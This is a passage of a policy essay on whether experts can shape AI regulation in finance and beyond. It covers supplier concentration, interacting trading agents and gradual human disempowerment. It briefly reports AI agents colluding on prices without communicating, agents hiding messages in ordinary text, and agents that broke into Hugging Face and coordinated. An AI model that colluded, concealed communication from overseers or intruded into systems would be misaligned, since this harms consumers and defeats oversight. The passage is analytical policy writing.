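Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that surveyed firms considered most important. But only 24% of the firms said they understood these suppliers' systems well, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey.

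In Britain, the Treasury can already designate a company as a "critical third party", which puts the services it sells to banks under the oversight of financial regulators. The company would bear much of the cost, through testing and reporting, and banks might have to pay for a backup model. Banks have too little reason to buy one unprompted. Suppose a backup costs a bank 3 million a year and would save it 200 million in a failure that happens once in a hundred years. The backup is worth 2 million a year to the bank, so the bank doesn't buy it. If the backup would also save customers and other banks 200 million in the same failure, it is worth 4 million a year in total, and a regulator has a good reason to require it.

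Finance meets most of the conditions for expert influence. Central bankers want a stable financial system but don't know how exposed it is to AI risks, and the experts are their own staff, who broadly agree on what could go wrong. Only a handful of suppliers would have to change, and if banks' cloud costs rose slightly, hardly any voters would notice the effect on mortgage prices.

Progress has still been slow. Regulators published their rules for critical third parties in November 2024. In April 2026 the Bank's deputy governor told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Treasury had not yet designated any third parties and was still gathering evidence (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained that the powers were "sitting unused". A minister told the committee that she expected the first decisions that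 year, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The experts had ready access to the central bank, but the measure depended on the Treasury, and the pressure on the Treasury to hurry came from elected politicians.

Experts have weaker policy tools internationally. The Financial Stability Board, chaired by the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, brings together the financial authorities of the main economies. Its 2025 report, *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector*, proposed indicators that authorities could track and included a case study of how firms depend on a few suppliers. But the Board's decisions don't bind its members, its advice is mostly about what to measure, and nobody has yet agreed how much dependence is too much.

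Quiet politics is also a risk, because regulators learn about AI in finance largely from the firms they regulate, through surveys, roundtables and a joint consortium. According to Breeden's letter, industry has welcomed the Bank's flexible approach. Industry support doesn't make the approach wrong, but a bank that saves money by using a popular model is unlikely to be the first to warn that too many other banks use it.

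### Agents that react to one another

An AI agent can also do harm by the way it interacts with other agents, even if each one does what its owner wants. Hammond, Chan and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the failures into three types:

- miscoordination, when agents have compatible aims but get in each other's way
- conflict, when their aims clash
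- collusion, when they cooperate at other people's expense.

The report also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including destabilising feedback, pressures that favour the most ruthless agents, and groups of agents that behave in ways no single member would.

Agents can collude without communicating. Suppose two shops let agents set their prices. While both prices are high, each shop earns 10 a day. An agent that undercuts its rival earns 15 on the first day, but the rival then cuts its own price and each earns 5 a day. After two days the undercutter has made 20, the same as if it had kept its price high, and from the third day it is worse off. Agents that learn by trial and error could therefore settle on high prices. According to 凤凰网, a Wharton business school study simulated programs trading with one another and found that they could end up manipulating prices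 in this way.

Competition authorities can't easily use their existing powers against this, because they usually have to show that companies made an agreement. Researchers are working on ways to detect it. *Colosseum (2026)* covers auditing collusion among agents that are supposed to cooperate, and cites other work on agents that divide up markets or hide messages in ordinary text.

So far the evidence comes mostly from simulations and a few incidents. Finance has offered little opportunity to observe agents acting autonomously. Although 80% of the firms that answered the full British survey used agents, only 2% gave them broad autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected agents to carry out trades or start payments within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself.

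This is an unusually good time for experts to influence policy on AI agents in finance. Experts have the most influence early, as Zito found, and regulators are still new to the subject. Firms have not yet built a business on autonomous trading, so they would lose little if regulators restricted it. In five years, a bank might have dismissed its traders and would lose much more. It is no longer early for cloud computing, because banks already depend on it.

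The FCA is the obvious body to act in Britain. In October it said firms must report significant AI failures and near-misses under its existing rules on major incidents. It also plans a framework covering how to identify an agent, what its owner has authorised it to do and who is responsible for its actions, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Firms that use agents would pay for the record-keeping. The FCA told Parliament the same month that it wasn't asking for new powers over AI.

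The Bank of England is working with other countries on simulations that could show when trading agents are likely to rush in the same direction. Breeden mentions the possibility of designing agents' goals to take account of public policy. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee looked at what might happen when many agents respond to similar information or deal with one another across firms. These studies and plans do not yet limit what an agent may do.

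Outside finance, experts would struggle to know whom to advise. An agent that books travel may deal with agents from a dozen industries in several countries, and no regulator is responsible for the whole exchange. The EU's AI Office supervises the makers of the most capable models, but a model that behaves well when tested alone may behave differently among a thousand others. Testing one agent could not have revealed how the agents that broke into Hugging Face would coordinate.

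Experts also agree less about the remedy than about the danger. The options include requiring agents to carry identification, slowing their transactions, keeping certain agents apart, and changing what agents learn to pursue. An identification rule seems the most likely next step, because it would help with several of the other remedies without requiring anyone to choose among them.

### A gradual loss of human influence

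*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even without a sudden advance in AI or a hostile system. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. As AI replaces that work, companies and governments will have less reason to consider what people want.

Taxes show how this might happen. Suppose a government gets 80% of its tax revenue from wages. If AI takes over much of the work, wages might supply only 30% and AI companies 60%. People could still vote, but ministers would have much more to fear from a company that threatened to leave than from workers who went on strike. No employer would have intended this. Each would have saved money by replacing some staff, and if one had refused, its competitors would still have gone ahead.

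People can hand over judgement as well as labour. The FCA says it intends to become an "agentic regulator". National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA is building AI tools to oversee 60,000 legal and accounting firms, and an agent to supervise about 9,000 smaller firms that report market transactions. It wants to free its staff for harder cases, which is sensible. But a supervisor who has stopped reading ordinary reports may become worse at noticing when the AI has misread one, and the FCA is one of the bodies that would have to oversee banks' use of AI.

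Critics doubt that the larger story is coherent. *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* examines the mechanisms in two such scenarios, one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by Kasirzadeh. It observes that these accounts assume, openly or not, that AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The assumption matters because an interruption could give governments time to respond. People who lost their jobs might also vote for higher taxes on AI companies, much as interwar unemployment created demand for the welfare state.

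Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by saying that the process needs no single transformative advance and could follow from present trends and incentives. They could also reply that workers won the welfare state when employers and armies needed them. But that argument concerns how future governments would treat people they no longer needed, which no measurement available today could settle.

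It is unclear who would act on the experts' warning. Parliaments and finance ministries could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, or reserve certain decisions for people. The owners of AI would pay, and so would customers if prices rose or growth slowed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)* describes a version of the same scenario and concludes that much of the work would have to be done downstream, by managing how AI enters society and ensuring people can meet their needs. A policy as narrow as a treaty on CFCs, which could focus on a few factories, would not work here.

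Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major social changes based on "novel fundamental research". No government appears to have adopted anything on that scale. Smaller rules help, such as the FCA's expectation that a named senior manager answers for each firm's AI systems, but they don't stop a firm from replacing most of its other staff. The call for fundamental research also implies that experts don't yet have a remedy to agree on.

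### How the conditions apply

The seven conditions came from cases about pollution, weapons and money, so the scores below are only a rough guide to AI.

| Condition | Banks that share models | Interaction among agents | Gradual loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials unsure of their interest | Partly; they want stability but don't know their exposure | Yes | Partly; many are sure that they want growth |
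| Experts agree on cause and remedy | Mostly | On the danger more than the remedy | No |
| Channel to those who decide | Yes, though the Treasury is slow | In finance | No single body is responsible |
| Harm measured and traced across borders | Dependence partly measured, failures rarely | Mostly simulations | No |
| Few actors and affordable substitutes | Few suppliers, but hard to replace | Few developers, many users | No |
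| Opponents late, weak or divided | Partly | Yes, for now | No |
| Costs inconspicuous to voters | Yes | Yes, for now | No |
| *Public salience* | Probably very low | Probably low, apart from major incidents | Considerable for jobs, unknown for the rest |

Experts have the best prospects of shaping policy on shared models and by far the worst on the loss of human influence. The difference between shared models and interacting agents is smaller than it looks in the table. Experts on shared models have a clearer problem and a law ready to use, but the suppliers are among the largest companies in the world and banks can't easily leave them. Experts on agents have weaker evidence, but their opponents are also weaker for now. If regulators settle the rules for trading agents before banks rely on them, these experts may get further than experts have with cloud companies.

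Experts do badly on the loss of human influence mainly because it concerns who should hold power, so Dahl's objection to rule by experts fully applies. Central bankers can treat a stable banking system as an agreed goal and advise on how to reach it, and ozone scientists could do the same with reducing skin cancer. There is no such agreement on how much income should go to the owners of machines, or how much efficiency a country should give up so that people keep making decisions.

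If a small group of experts redesigned taxes and government without consulting the public, they would take away some of the public influence they meant to protect.

The group also could not expect to remain unnoticed, because a tax on automation or a rule that kept people in certain jobs would directly affect wages and prices. The AP-NORC poll found that about as many Americans wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers as wanted AI kept under human control. The issue is closer to ordinary employment politics, with unions, parties and elections, than to the chemistry of the stratosphere. Experts could still take part, as the Keynesian economists did in the 1940s.

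### Could experts secure monitoring first?

Experts who can't get governments to fix a problem may still get them to start measuring it. Monitoring is cheap, and officials can agree to it before they agree on what is wrong. The ozone negotiations began this way, with the Vienna Convention. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a similar case in 2019, urging people to start working out norms and institutions during "a time of relative calm" so they would not have to invent them in a crisis.

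Britain already surveys its financial firms every two years, and the FCA's rule on near-misses could provide early evidence of problems among AI agents. Statisticians also track the share of national income that goes to wages, which could help reveal a loss of human influence. Governments could add the share of official decisions that AI makes without anyone checking them. Chan and colleagues have proposed a similar measure for research at AI companies. A minister who thought *Gradual Disempowerment* was far-fetched could still agree to publish these figures, because ten years without change would support her view.

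These measurements are difficult to make. Roland (2025), in *Financial authorities' AI monitoring still at an early stage, FSB tells G-20*, reports that the obstacles described by the Financial Stability Board include the lack of an agreed definition of AI and the difficulty of comparing countries or judging which services are critical. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) adds that dependence on suppliers and correlations between markets are particularly hard to monitor because data are scarce. The British survey has only 105 full responses, all self-reported by firms.

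Monitoring can also replace action, as it did in the Mediterranean. Oezcan (2025), a member of the Financial Stability Board's staff, told a seminar in Helsinki that AI adoption was not yet transformational and that existing frameworks addressed many of the vulnerabilities. Both claims may well be true, but a company that opposed new rules could also make them.

The ozone regime avoided this because governments had agreed in advance to review their limits when the science changed. Experts on shared models could ask for a similar commitment. If three suppliers provided more than, say, 60% of the models that British banks use, a rule might require the Treasury to designate them within six months or explain to Parliament why it would not. Such a rule would be harder to obtain than a survey, because the suppliers would see at once what they might lose. Their share in the survey is already 54%,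 so they would also have a reason to fight the rule now.

The arrangement would eventually have to be international, since the same models serve banks in many countries. Bailey has called for countries, and China in particular, to cooperate in testing new models before and after release, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Governments could agree on a test for a model's effect on bank lending without sharing a view of how society should be run. A threshold for human influence would be harder to agree on, because somebody would first have to decide how much influence people ought to keep.
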